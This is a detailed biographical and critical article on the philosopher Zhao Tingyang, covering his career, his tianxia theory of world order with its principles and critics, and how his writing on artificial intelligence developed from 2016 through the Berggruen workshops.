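# Zhao Tingyang: career, tianxia philosophy and writing on artificial intelligence

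## Education, posts and international affiliations

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳, born 1961) is a Chinese philosopher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) in Beijing. He is best known for his theory of tianxia, an old Chinese term that literally means "all under heaven". Zhao uses it for a world order that includes everyone and treats the whole world, instead of the nation state, as the unit of politics. He had begun publishing on machine intelligence by 2016 and collected his essays on it in a Chinese-language book in 2022. Before taking up either topic, he worked on aesthetics, ethics and the nature of philosophy. Much of his later career has involved institutions in France and the United States as well as China.

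### Education

According to library records, Zhao Tingyang was born on 25 June 1961 in Shantou, a port city in Guangdong province. The birthplace comes from *Zhao, Tingyang, 1961-* in VIAF, an international file that libraries use to tell authors apart. The full date comes from *Zhao, Tingyang (1961-06-25)*, a record at the University of Notre Dame's Hesburgh Libraries.

Zhao took a bachelor's degree at Renmin University of China in Beijing and then a master's at CASS, which trains its own graduate students. The page *Zhao Tingyang* on the ranking site AcademicInfluence.com also lists a doctorate from Fudan University in Shanghai, but it gives no source, and the biography on the same page mentions only Renmin and CASS. The doctorate is therefore best disregarded unless better evidence emerges. Not having one would not be unusual, since China awarded its first doctorates only in the early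 1980s and many scholars of Zhao's generation became professors without one.

UCASS's *赵汀阳* (2023), Zhao's faculty page at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, lists posts, honours and publications but no degrees or years of study. The earliest paper it lists is a 1986 article on Kant's aesthetics, published when Zhao was about 25. A paper on Husserl's account of consciousness followed in 1987.

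### The academy and its titles

CASS, the Chinese state's research academy for the humanities and social sciences, reports to the State Council, China's cabinet. Its institutes employ full-time researchers who publish, advise the government and teach graduate students. Zhao is a *yanjiuyuan*, or research fellow, a rank equivalent to full professor, and he supervises doctoral students. The academy's university places him in its foreign philosophy section, which fits his early papers on Kant, Husserl and Wittgenstein.

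The first honour listed on Zhao's CV is *xuebu weiyuan*, literally "member of an academic division", which English-language pages usually render as "member of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences" (CASS). It is the academy's highest academic title and only a small fraction of its researchers hold it, so a "member" in this sense is much closer to a fellow of a national academy than to an employee. The CV also lists "Great Wall scholar", a distinction from a CASS scheme that supports established researchers.

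Zhao's remaining honours come from state and Communist Party bodies outside the academy, which have chosen his work for support. He receives a special allowance from the State Council, a stipend that the government gives to experts in many fields. He is a "leading talent" in philosophy and social science under the national Ten Thousand Talents programme, which the Party's Organization Department set up with several ministries. He also belongs to a programme for "cultural masters and four batches of talent", which the Party's Propaganda Department runs. The four batches are theorists, journalists, publishers, and writers and artists. None of these honours is a political office.

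Zhao also has many part-time posts. UCASS lists a professorship at Renmin University's school of philosophy, research affiliations with ethics centres at Peking University and Tsinghua University, guest professorships at Zhejiang University and Northeast Normal University, and a chair at Xidian University, a technical university in Xi'an. He is also a senior researcher at a reform and development institute of CITIC, the state-owned conglomerate whose publishing arm has published several of his books.

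The faculty page is dated August 2023, but the CV was last updated in December 2018, according to a line at its foot. The CV's book list therefore omits Zhao's published letters with the anthropologist Alain Le Pichon (2019), the University of California Press edition of *All under Heaven* (2021) and the 2022 collection on artificial intelligence. Some guest posts may have ended since then, or Zhao may have taken on others. The two main CASS positions appear unchanged, since The Paper, a Chinese news site, introduces him in an interview as both *xuebu weiyuan* and research fellow of the Institute of Philosophy.

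### Work before tianxia

Zhao had published thirteen books, including essay collections and one popular introduction to thinking, by the time *The Tianxia System* appeared in 2005. The first, *Aesthetics and the Aesthetics of the Future* (1990), came out of the field in which he had started. *The Crisis of Philosophy* (1992) dealt with the state of the discipline, as did papers such as "The Difficulties of Ontology" and "The Meta-Nature of Philosophy". He moved to ethics in *On Possible Lives* (1994), where he asked what makes a life worth living before asking which rules a person should obey. The book had gone through six printings according to the Harvard-Yenching Institute's profile *Zhao Tingyang*, from around 2013.

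In 1995 Zhao named the method behind this work in a paper called "Ethical Analysis without a Standpoint". Under this method, a philosopher may use any standpoint, whether religious, liberal or Confucian, to examine a problem, but may not treat holding it as a reason for believing it. One obvious difficulty is that choosing among standpoints seems to need a criterion, which itself looks like another standpoint. The method nonetheless explains why Zhao's later writing tries to judge institutions by whether all the parties could accept them. By 1996 Zhao was also working on human rights, in a paper that treats them as requiring something in return. A decade later this became the theory of "credit human rights", under which people receive their rights in advance and keep them by meeting their obligations to others.

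The word tianxia first appears in the titles of Zhao's listed papers in 2003. He had then been publishing for seventeen years and had already published abroad.

### Transcultura, Le Pichon and Debray

Four of the first five foreign publications listed on Zhao's CV, dated 2000 to 2003, came out in France. His link there was Alain Le Pichon, a French anthropologist he met in 1999. Le Pichon founded the Transcultura institute with the novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco. According to the author notes in a book by Le Pichon and Yue, he has run a programme of "reciprocal anthropology" since 1982, first with Africa and later with China, India and Iran. Anthropology had long sent Europeans to study other peoples. In Le Pichon's programme, scholars from those societies also study Europe, and each side writes an account of the other.

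Yue Daiyun, a professor at Peking University, headed Transcultura's Chinese institute and edited its journal, *Dialogue Transculturel*, where Zhao published four papers between 2000 and 2006. Zhao became a member of Transcultura's steering body and, according to the Harvard-Yenching Institute, curator of its Chinese programme. Le Pichon brought Zhao's work to French readers. He included two of Zhao's papers in a volume he edited in 2003 and three more, two of them on tianxia and the concept of "world", in another in 2011.

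About fifteen years after they met, the two began exchanging letters on whether cultures can understand one another, and continued for nearly three years. CITIC Press published the letters as *The Shadow of Monotheism* in March 2019. The two discussed the book that June at a public seminar, which the Berggruen Institute's *Ten Scenes of Chinese and Western Thought Excitation* (2019) likens to a light conversation between old friends.

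*Stepping out of Monotheistic Religion, but not yet out of Monotheism*, a long review by Xiao and Liu, lays out the argument in the letters. Le Pichon, a self-described "metaphysical Catholic", compares himself and Zhao to card players, one holding monotheism as the trump and the other polytheism. Zhao calls himself a pantheistic philosopher. He distinguishes monotheism as a religion from monotheism as a way of thinking, which treats one set of principles as final and excludes the rest. In his account, modern Europeans mostly stopped going to church but kept this way of thinking. He says its modern forms include democratic politics, the story of progress and the idea of human rights grounded in an absolute individual.

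Their sharpest difference concerns how human beings stand to Heaven, or to God. Le Pichon wanted to know what connects the two, since in the Catholic tradition a priest, a prophet or the Church must stand between them. Zhao answered that Chinese thought has never required a go-between, and set out four versions of the idea that Heaven and humanity are one:

- In the early Zhou dynasty, the Duke of Zhou's circle held that the mandate of Heaven shows itself in where the people's loyalty lies.
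- Laozi held that human beings move and change along with Heaven.
- Confucians of the Han dynasty drew analogies between events in the sky and human affairs.
- The Neo-Confucians of the Song and Ming dynasties simply assumed that Heaven and humanity share one nature.

Zhao thought the two oldest versions explained more than the later two, though none did so perfectly. When pressed on why one tradition needs an intermediary and the other does not, he replied that neither has a necessary reason and that it is a matter of tradition. This answer is candid, but it weakens his case against monotheistic thinking. If neither starting point has a better claim to truth, his case has to rest on the consequences of that thinking, such as religious and ideological conflict, which are a matter for historical evidence more than for philosophy.

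Xiao and Liu, who read Zhao sympathetically, credit him with most of the constructive answers in the book. Le Pichon seems to have seen their roles similarly, since he admitted sidestepping Zhao's strictly logical questions in favour of a poetic style. The letters also briefly mention superintelligent machines as one of the dangers that a culture of unlimited individual will might create for itself.

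Zhao's other, better-known French correspondent was Régis Debray, a political philosopher who advised President François Mitterrand on foreign policy from 1981 to 1988 and founded "mediology", the study of how culture and technology together shape society. Zhao contributed a chapter on freedom and harmony to a 2013 volume that Debray co-edited. In 2014 the two published a book of letters, *Du Ciel à la Terre* ("From Heaven to Earth"), with Les Arènes in Paris, and CITIC Press issued a Chinese version that year. They later exchanged an essay and a reply for an American audience in *Tianxia*, published in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine.

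### Harvard and the Berggruen Institute

From January to May 2013, Zhao was at Harvard University, attached to both the Department of East Asian Languages and Civilizations and the Harvard-Yenching Institute, a foundation that supports Asian studies and brings Asian scholars to Harvard. The institute calls him a visiting lecturer, while his CV gives his title as "Pusey Distinguished Fellow". He may well have held both titles, but the institute's own record is the safer source to cite for what he did there.

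Zhao's connection with the Berggruen Institute, a US-based research institute with a China centre at Peking University, has lasted longer and matters more for what came after. The institute's profile *Tingyang Zhao* lists him as a fellow of that centre for 2018–19, a senior fellow of the Peking University institute, and a speaker at its Planetary Summit. The two fellowship titles may describe a single appointment that the institute then extended, rather than a fellowship followed by a promotion. Zhao's CV already included the senior title in December 2018, in the middle of the fellowship, and the biography printed with the Debray exchange calls him a "2018-2019 Berggruen Institute senior fellow".

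The fellowship gave Zhao an English-language platform. Noema magazine's author page, *Zhao Tingyang*, has his essays on tianxia from February 2018 and June 2020. The institute presents the theory to its readers as an answer to Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" and an alternative to Kant's plan for perpetual peace, placing Zhao in a debate Western readers already know. The institute's China centre also involved him in its workshop and book on artificial intelligence.

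### Standing towards the Chinese state

Zhao works for CASS, a state academy close to the Party. One former CASS president also sat on the Party's 18th Central Committee, according to China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials. Zhao's CV lists no Party or government office. VIAF lists the State Council as an affiliation, probably because a cataloguer misread his special allowance from the Council as a post.

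The most direct description of his politics is in the interview in The Paper, titled 一位哲学的劳动者 ("A Philosophical Worker"). It describes Zhao as a non-partisan who has always upheld the Four Cardinal Principles and supports the leadership of the Communist Party and its basic line and policies. Deng Xiaoping laid down the four principles in 1979: the socialist road, the people's democratic dictatorship, the leadership of the Party, and Marxism–Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. In Chinese politics, "non-partisan" is a recognised category for prominent people who belong to no party and whom the Party consults as a group; it does not imply neutrality. Because the sentence about Zhao follows a standard formula and is written in the third person, it is weak evidence of what he privately thinks and rather better evidence of how Chinese officials want to present him.

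In 2007 and 2008 Zhao published three papers in an internal edition of *Social Sciences in China*, the academy's leading journal. Internal editions have a restricted readership, which in China often includes officials. One paper was about the ethical turn in Confucian politics. Another, published in the year of the Sichuan earthquake, was about disaster relief and the universal meaning of Chinese values. The third, which Zhao also published openly in the journal *Philosophical Research*, proposed least harm and greatest compatibility as two principles for democracy. So he was writing about political values for people close to government.

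According to a 2008 essay in the French review La Vie des idées, the revival of Confucianism in China may be a political use of culture, but it is also, and perhaps above all, a way for Chinese intellectuals to take part in politics. The essay's reading list includes Zhao's *The Tianxia System*, and both descriptions fit his career. Party and state programmes have honoured him, and he has used a concept from the Chinese classics to argue, at home and abroad, about how the world ought to be governed.

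## The tianxia theory and the books that set it out

The tianxia theory starts from the complaint that nobody in international politics speaks for the world as a whole. Governments speak for states, and bodies such as the United Nations give those governments a place to bargain. Zhao (2009), in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, calls the result a "failed world". He considers it more serious than the "failed states" that occupied American policy at the time, because no country can do well while the world around it is in disorder.

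### The missing standpoint

In 1966 the British scholar Martin Wight asked why there was no international theory to match the large body of theory about the state. Zhao asks instead why there is no world theory. In his view, international thinking takes states with separate interests as given, so it can offer at best a balance between them. In *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven' (Tian-xia, 天下)*, Zhao (2006) had already proposed "world-ness" as a principle to go beyond "internationality". He finds a precedent in Laozi, who advised looking at a family as a family, a state as a state, and all under heaven as all under heaven.

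Zhao describes the United Nations as an agora without a polis, a public square with no city around it. Its members can talk there, but it has no power to hold back a superpower. He doesn't share the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's hope that better dialogue might make up for this, because two sides can fully understand each other and still not accept each other.

Zhao also says a political institution should work at every level, from the family to the world. He thinks Western democracy fails this test because most liberals take it for granted at home but reject it between nations. The charge of inconsistency has some force, but the test itself is harder to defend, since an arrangement that suits a village might work badly for eight billion people simply because there are more of them.

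### The Zhou model

Zhao takes his model from the founding of the Zhou dynasty some 3,000 years ago. The Zhou, a tribe of fewer than 70,000 people by his figures, overthrew the Shang, who numbered more than a million. They then had to hold together about a thousand tribes, some larger than their own. In *Debating China's Future*, Zhao (2008) presents tianxia as their solution, a system meant to appeal to the peoples they could not control by force.

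The 2009 paper describes a central government that ruled a royal domain about twice the size of a large sub-state. It managed shared rivers and minerals, settled disputes, decided whether each sub-state was legitimate and could send punitive expeditions against one that broke the common law. The sub-states ran their own economies and kept their own customs, and people could move freely among them. The armies of the centre and of large, medium and small sub-states were in the ratio 6:3:2:1, so two large sub-states acting together could match the centre. Zhao counts this as a safeguard because a government that abused its position had to fear revolution.

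The same weakness brought the system down when strong sub-states outgrew the centre. In 221 BC the ruler of Qin annexed the others and founded a centralised empire. Zhao says the Zhou system declined because it was "too good to exist". A less generous reading is that it had no way to restrain an ambitious member, which is the first problem any world government would have to solve. Zhao accepts that the old design would need major changes before anyone could use it again.

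### A world with no outside

Zhao keeps mainly the scope of the Zhou tianxia. In his account, the word has three meanings: all the land under the sky, the shared choice or "hearts" of all peoples, and an institution that governs the world. An empire that conquered every country would have the land but not the hearts, so it would not be a tianxia.

From this he draws internalization, the first of three principles that he now calls "constitutional". It means bringing every country into one shared system, so that nobody is left outside to suffer the harm others cause. Economists call such harm a negative externality, as when smoke drifts across a border. Zhao illustrates the attitude behind this with an old story. A man from the state of Jing lost his bow and did not look for it, saying that another man of Jing would find it. Confucius thought he should have left out "of Jing", and Laozi would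 have left out "man" as well.

In a June 2025 review on Ohio State University's *All under Heaven* page, the historian Peter Zarrow explains that Zhao would keep national sovereignty but limit it by a "world sovereignty" over questions that affect all humanity. Zhao named nuclear weapons, climate change, global finance and artificial intelligence among these questions at a discussion in Berlin in November 2019, later published by Zhao, Feger and colleagues as *Berlin debates*. He wants a world constitution to cover them and a "smart democracy" in which people vote for what they want and committees of scholars then approve or veto the choice. In *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, the sociologist Sari Hanafi (2024) asked him who would pick the experts. Zhao suggested going by reputation, such as major scientific prizes, and admitted that he had no perfect solution.

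### The ontology of coexistence

Zhao bases his argument for including everyone on the claim that a thing is what it is only through its relations with other things, so existence presupposes coexistence. He begins with relations, whereas much modern Western political thought begins with individuals and then tries to explain how they come to have relations. In his 2008 summary of the theory, Zhao makes relations the basic unit of analysis and calls the outcome a "compatible universalism", one that applies everywhere without requiring everyone to become alike.

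This is also how he understands harmony. He quotes an old text in which the minister Yanzi tells his duke that agreement is not harmony, because nobody would eat a soup made of water and more water. Zhao has since come to prefer "compatibility" as the English word for it.

In Berlin he argued that people who are aware of their existence want to go on existing, and can only do so among others. Their first concern should therefore be to avoid the worst that others could do to them, which puts mutual security ahead of private gain. He concluded that nobody should gain unless everyone does.

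The last step is the weak one, because people who depend on each other may depend unequally, and a strong party can feel safe while a weak one gets very little. The Berlin philosopher Stefan Gosepath pointed out that a dominant member of a group might rationally keep things as they are for a long time. Zhao agreed that this was a real danger, but answered that all human beings are fortunately weak, which gives each of them a reason to want morality. That is plausible for individuals but less so for states, some of which are much stronger than their neighbours.

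### Relational rationality

Zhao's second constitutional principle concerns how people choose. He distinguishes individual rationality, which seeks the greatest gain for oneself, from relational rationality, which puts reducing mutual hostility first. In his 2018 essay for the Berggruen Institute, *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us From Global Chaos*, he adds that relational reasoners are much more averse to risk. He does not want to abolish self-interest, and told the Berlin meeting that a full account of practical reason needs both kinds, along with the collective reasoning that groups use.

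He explained the difference there with arithmetic, some of it deliberately wrong. Individual rationality can produce 1 + 1 = 2, a perfectly fair division, but this almost never happens. It can also produce 1 − 1 = 0, when both sides ruin each other, or 2 + 0 = 2, when the winner takes everything. Relational rationality aims at 1 + 1 = 3. Zhao's examples came from the Chinese countryside, where neighbours used to help one another build houses and bring in crops without pay or exact accounts. Such trust makes cooperation easier and creates opportunities that neither side would have alone.

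Walter Pfannkuche of the University of Kassel asked what relational rationality adds. Philosophers such as David Gauthier had already argued that self-interested people do best by limiting themselves, because others will only cooperate with those they trust. Zhao replied that relational rationality rules out war and winner-takes-all results, while individual rationality only makes them avoidable. The village examples do not resolve this disagreement, because a farmer who expects help next year has a selfish reason to help now.

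### Confucian improvement

The third principle, Confucian improvement, is a standard for judging change under which one party gains if and only if every other party gains too. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Zhao thinks that standard is too weak, because one side can take all the gain.

Suppose two countries each begin with a payoff of 5. The table compares four possible changes under three standards. Under the Kaldor–Hicks standard, which Zhao also rejects, a change is acceptable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

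| Change from (5, 5) | Pareto | Kaldor–Hicks | Confucian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 5) | passes | passes | fails |
| (7, 7) | passes | passes | passes |
| (12, 6) | passes | passes | passes |
| (12, 4) | fails | passes | fails |

The move to (8, 5) fails Zhao's standard because the second country gains nothing. The move to (12, 6) passes even though the first country gains seven times as much as the second, so the standard does not require equal gains. Judged by results alone, the standard matches what economists call a strict Pareto improvement, one that makes everybody better off. Zhao described it similarly in Berlin, as everyone getting a Pareto improvement at once.

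Zhao's earlier definition requires more than a good result. In 2009 he devoted a paper to the idea, "An Interpretation of Harmony in Terms of Confucian Improvement", and defined it in his *Diogenes* paper of the same year. In that definition, player X benefits if Y benefits and loses if Y loses, and helping Y becomes X's dominant strategy, meaning X's best move whatever Y does. Later versions replace "if" with "if and only if". Read in one direction, the earlier wording would allow (8, 5), because it does not cover the case in which Y neither gains nor loses. But Zhao calls the relation reciprocal, so it must also hold with the players swapped. X's gain must then bring a gain for Y, which rules out (8, 5).

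On this fuller definition, reaching (7, 7) once is not enough, because the rules must also tie the two gains together. If X can choose between (8, 5) and (7, 7), a selfish X chooses (8, 5). If a rule pools the total and splits it equally, the first option becomes (6.5, 6.5) and the second stays at (7, 7), so X prefers the second. Zhao does not propose this rule, but Zhao and Debray write in their essay that Confucian improvement requires "institutional arrangements".

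Zhao takes the principle from a line in the *Analects* that says, roughly, that people who wish to establish themselves should help to establish others. The strict "if and only if" condition is Zhao's addition to the Chinese text, and it has awkward results. It rejects a change from (50, 5) to (50, 9), which would help a poor country without hurting a rich one, but accepts a change from (50, 5) to (90, 6). With nearly 200 states in the world, a rule that every state must gain from a change would block many changes.

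Pfannkuche raised a related objection, that even a slave society can make Pareto improvements. Zhao conceded that his standard cannot guarantee a fully just or equal society and claimed only that it does better than the alternatives.

### The books and their translations

Zhao first published the theory in 2003 in "Empire and the Tianxia System", an article in the journal *World Philosophy*. Jiangsu Education Press published his book *The Tianxia System* in 2005, and Renmin University Press reissued it in 2011. Zhang (2010) reviewed the book for English-speaking readers under the title "The Tianxia System: World Order in a Chinese Utopia". Zhao rejects the label "utopia" and calls his future world a "contopia", a shared world that people could build.

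The English papers of 2006 to 2009 brought the theory to readers abroad, and Zhao described the last of them as a new and improved statement of it. *Investigations of the Bad World*, also from 2009, has the subtitle "Political Philosophy as First Philosophy". Its title reflects his view, which he still holds, that a political theory should work in bad possible worlds as well as good ones. He criticises the American philosopher John Rawls on this ground, arguing that Rawls's theory suits only developed societies of liberals.

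The fullest version of the theory is 天下的当代性 ("The Contemporary Relevance of Tianxia"), which CITIC published in 2016. Les Éditions du Cerf published a French edition, *Tianxia, tout sous un même ciel*, in 2018. Suhrkamp published Michael Kahn-Ackermann's German translation, *Alles unter dem Himmel*, and describes the book as Zhao's main work. *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* (2019), translated by Liqing Tao, is much shorter, at 68 pages. The University of California Press published Joseph Harroff's translation, *All under Heaven: The Tianxia System for a Possible World Order*, in 2021.

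*All under Heaven* almost certainly translates the 2016 book, though catalogues and articles often treat it as a translation of the 2005 one, probably because "The Tianxia System" appears in its subtitle. Its three parts follow the plan of the 2016 book, which moves from the story of the concept to China as a state with a tianxia inside it, and then to the future. The translation's introduction, on redefining politics through tianxia, corresponds to an article that UCASS lists for 2015, ten years after *The Tianxia System* came out. The German edition is certainly a translation of the 2016 book, which the Berlin proceedings name as its original.

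### A new hegemony

The political scientist William Callahan published the best-known criticism in 2008, in an article titled "Chinese Visions of World Order: Post-hegemonic or a New Hegemony?" He argued that Zhao's theory proposes a new hegemony, which updates the hierarchy of imperial China for the present century. In his view, a promise to include everyone offers little comfort to people who would rather stay outside the system. Callahan still thought the theory worth reading, and reprinted Zhao's 2006 paper in a collection he edited in 2011.

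Zhao answered the same worry in Berlin. He said someone from Liechtenstein or Brazil could just as well have proposed the theory, and that no country may own the system it describes. He also said he had set out to remove hierarchy and a dominant centre from the old idea. A review in the Asian Review of Books, *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance*, supports him on the 2019 book, finding no special role in it for China. But Ralph Weber of the University of Basel thought the 2016 book implied that China ought to become the core of a new tianxia. Zhao did not address that point in his reply to Weber.

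The Chinese leadership's use of similar language makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. Xi Jinping told a meeting of foreign political parties in 2017 that the Chinese had always hoped for "one family under heaven", and Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung (2024) see a vision of tianxia behind the Party's "community of common destiny". Zhao is not responsible for how politicians use the word, but his theory leaves open who would decide what the common good requires, as the Berlin philosopher Robin Celikates pointed out. Zhao answered that harmony means things can exist together, so it belongs to no particular culture. But people disagree about which ways of life can exist together, and some authority would have to settle those disagreements.

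### The use of history

Ge Zhaoguang, a historian at Fudan University, objects that the tianxia of the past was nothing like Zhao's. The historical tianxia separated the inner from the outer, the Chinese from the "barbarians" and the high from the low, and rulers often maintained it by force. Ge thinks that Zhao and others have read a modern ideal back into the old texts, at a time when China's rise has made that ideal attractive.

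Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at the same university, made a similar case in Berlin. He said that clear records begin only when the Zhou were already in decline, and that their effective rule lasted just 275 years, which compares badly with Rome. Zhao replied that the political model survived for about 800 years. More importantly, he said that what happened under the Zhou matters little to his theory, much of which he had invented himself. This is a fair defence of the philosophy, but it means he can no longer offer the Zhou as evidence that such a system works, as he did in 2009 when he credited the Zhou system with centuries of peace.

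Zhao's view of the family's role in politics has also changed. In a 2007 paper on Confucian politics, he argued that Confucians had wrongly absorbed politics into ethics and had failed to extend family love to everyone else. Two years later he wrote that world peace was impossible unless world government followed the family model. When Gosepath objected in 2019 that Confucian rulers treat their people like children, Zhao agreed that the hierarchy was a serious fault. The three constitutional principles do not mention the family.

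### An American tianxia

The sociologist Salvatore Babones accepts the concept but says that Zhao applies it to the wrong country. *American Tianxia* (2017), whose title is a term the historian Wang Gungwu coined in 2013, argues that a tianxia already exists, with the United States at its centre. In his account, foreign elites look to America for approval much as rulers near China once looked to the emperor. Ambitious people everywhere also have good reason to keep the system going, because their careers depend on it.

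Zhao responded in 2018 with an article titled "What Exactly Is Tianxia?", which names Babones's "American tianxia" in its subtitle. He had already given his main reason for rejecting the name in the 2009 paper, where he wrote that the United States wanted to win every game and also to make the rules, and that no order can last when one player does both. By his definition, an American tianxia is therefore an empire. Both could be right, because Babones describes how power and status work now, while Zhao describes what a legitimate order would require. The comparison still poses some difficulty for Zhao, since the Zhou king also took part in the game whose rules he enforced.

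### Kant's perpetual peace

Zhao told the Berlin meeting that he had long believed in Immanuel Kant's theory of peace. In a 1795 essay, Kant proposed that republics should form a league against war while each kept its sovereignty. Zhao gave up the idea when he decided that it could not meet Samuel Huntington's challenge. He argues that a Kantian peace works only among states with similar values, religions and political systems, and that the hardest conflicts arise between states that differ. This is a little unfair to Kant, who required republican government but expected differences of religion and language to continue. Kant even saw some use in these differences, because they kept peoples from merging under a single despotic power.

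Kant and Zhao are closer on ethics. Kant asked people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Zhao rejects any strategy that defeats itself once everyone imitates it. He has also rewritten the Golden Rule, so that people should not treat others in ways those others would not want, even if they would accept such treatment themselves. Hans Feger, who chaired the Berlin discussion, thought the two were still far apart. Kant's morality depends on autonomy, meaning that individuals give themselves the moral law, and Feger said that Confucian ethics, which lacks this idea, had helped autocrats stay in power. Zhao conceded that the lack of autonomy had brought China many disasters and said that Chinese philosophy should adopt the idea.

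Kant and Zhao differ most over power. Kant left states free because he feared a world government, while Zhao wants an authority above them and so has to explain what would keep it both effective and restrained. Luise Müller of the Dresden University of Technology compared the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which each hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes all of them, and each must trust the others not to leave. She asked whether a central power would have to punish those who left. Zhao did not think altruism could hold such a system together, and he distrusted both political authority and ordinary democracy. He said that his argument was only a theoretical starting point and that he doubted any theory could guarantee success in practice.

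## How and when artificial intelligence entered the work

Zhao's first listed paper on machine intelligence appeared in 2016, the same year as the fullest version of the tianxia theory. He wrote little on the subject at first. His publication list at UCASS, which runs to December 2018, contains more than 90 papers in Chinese and 32 in foreign languages. Only two of the Chinese papers and none of the foreign-language ones have the word for "intelligence" in their titles.

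### The forking essays

The 2016 paper was the third in a series about what Zhao calls *fencha* (分叉), a fork or branching. The first was "The Forking of Time", a work of metaphysics published in the journal *Philosophical Research* in 2014 (no. 6).

"The Moral Forking of the Trolley" followed in the same journal in 2015 (no. 5). It is about the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and at a fork in the rails the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one.

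"The Forking of Intelligence" (智能的分叉) then applied the idea to machines. It appeared in *World Philosophy* (2016, no. 5), the journal where Zhao had first set out the tianxia theory thirteen years earlier.

East China Normal University Press published the book *Four Bifurcations* (四种分叉) in 2017. "Bifurcation" translates the same Chinese word as "forking" in the titles of the three papers, so three of the book's four parts presumably correspond to them. UCASS lists no fourth paper with "forking" in its title, so the remaining part was either new or began under another name. It may have begun as "The First Philosophical Word", which *Philosophical Research* published in late 2016.

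The publication record doesn't show what prompted the 2016 essay, but the series it belongs to is a better explanation than AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March of that year. The series was already two years old by then, and intelligence was a natural next case for someone working through different kinds of branching. Zhao's later writing doesn't treat Go programs as a turning point either. He mentions AlphaGo Zero, a stronger successor, as an interesting robot that threatens nobody. The match may still have given the topic some urgency, and Zhao had enough time to write a response, since *World Philosophy* comes out every two months and its fifth issue would have appeared around September.

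Zhao mentioned superintelligent machines in passing in his letters to Alain Le Pichon, which date from about 2014 to 2017. This is further evidence that his interest in artificial intelligence grew out of his own work.

### Near worries and distant concerns

By the end of 2017 Zhao was discussing artificial intelligence with engineers. On 27 December he responded to a lecture at Peking University by Chen Xiaoping of the University of Science and Technology of China, whose team had built a humanoid robot called Jia Jia. Peking University's Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences hosted the event with the Berggruen Institute's new China centre, and more than 40 people came.

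Zhao asked whether people need artificial intelligence to work or to think for them, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop*. He said the technology might provide for people's welfare but harm their relationships with one another. He considered its use in weapons the most dangerous threat and proposed the tianxia system to restrain high-risk actions. This is the earliest dated instance in these records of Zhao connecting his political theory with artificial intelligence.

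Four months later he published a long essay in the journal *Zhexue Dongtai* ("Philosophical Trends"; 2018, no. 4). Its title, 人工智能"革命"的"近忧"和"远虑", means roughly "The 'Near Worries' and 'Distant Concerns' of the AI 'Revolution'". The wording comes from a saying in the *Analects* that people who don't think about what is distant will soon have worries close at hand. Zhao's near worries are self-driving cars, unemployment, weaker ties between people, and weapons, and his distant concern is superintelligence.

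Two of the near-term worries and the tianxia remedy had come up at the December meeting. In the section on cars, Zhao returns to the trolley problem, the subject of the 2015 paper, and distinguishes it from the choices a self-driving car faces.

The essay reached English-speaking readers within about two months. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, translated Chinese writing on AI policy in a weekly newsletter, ChinAI. He gave all of issue 14, *The Bostrom of China?*, to Zhao's essay, which he did only for translations he thought particularly important. The title refers to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the risks of superintelligent machines to a wide audience. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ding led the work on China in a programme on AI governance.

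Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. He asked a professor of political philosophy, who told him that Zhao was very influential in China and that she often read his work. Ding's comparison with Bostrom therefore rested on a single text, and he put a question mark after it. The comparison fits the essay's subject better than Zhao's career, because Bostrom had worked on risks to human survival for well over a decade before *Superintelligence*, while Zhao had published for thirty years before writing about intelligent machines.

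Ding also wanted to dispel what he called the "fiction" that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics. One essay was enough to disprove that claim, but not to establish how common such discussion was.

Zhao's next article, *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (Zhao, 2019), dealt only with the distant concern. He asked what would have to happen for a machine to become aware of itself and able to remake its own rules. The article opened the January issue of the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* (vol. 41, no. 1, pp. 1–8), which covers the philosophy, history and sociology of science and technology. The article's keywords are "Turing machine", "Godel" and "Humanization". Zhao had so far written about AI for philosophers, and this journal's readers were closer to the sciences.

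### The Berggruen questions and the workshops

The Berggruen Institute set up its China centre in November 2017, according to a book description on AbeBooks. The centre soon began bringing Chinese philosophers and AI scientists together. The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a press release for the book that came out of these meetings, lists the questions it put to them. In substance, they were:

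- What is the core of human nature, and how are new technologies changing it?
- What ethical framework, if any, should govern relations between humans and machines?
- If machines are to learn or contain human values, which values should those be?
- What direction should research in Chinese philosophy take?

Two of the centre's workshops took place in March and are easy to confuse. The first was on 17 and 18 March 2018, and the Berggruen Institute's *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics* describes it as the start of the series. Chen Xiaoping spoke about how AI had learned to solve large practical problems. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described his attempts to build machines modelled on the brain, and Luo Dingsheng of Peking University discussed nursing robots and old people's privacy. CASS was represented, but the account does not list Zhao as a speaker.

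The second workshop, "When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers", had sixteen speakers. The Berggruen Institute's report of the same name places it at Peking University "in late March" without giving a year. The year was most likely 2019, because the 2018 workshop was in mid-March and had a different programme, and by March 2020 the Chinese book announced at the second workshop was already coming out. Zhao probably took part, since the report attributes to the workshop the remark that "modern society believes infinite technological advancement can create miracles", and nearly the same sentence appears in his chapter of the book.

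### *Intelligence and Wisdom*

Song Bing, who directed the China centre, edited the Chinese volume, 智慧与智能, which CITIC Press published in March 2020. Its seventeen contributors draw on Confucianism, Daoism, Buddhism and Western philosophy. In her introduction, she wrote that Confucian scholars were the most alarmed, because robots that offer affection or care for the old threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics depends. She also noted that Chinese traditions often do not put human beings at the centre of the world and are relatively comfortable with change and uncertainty.

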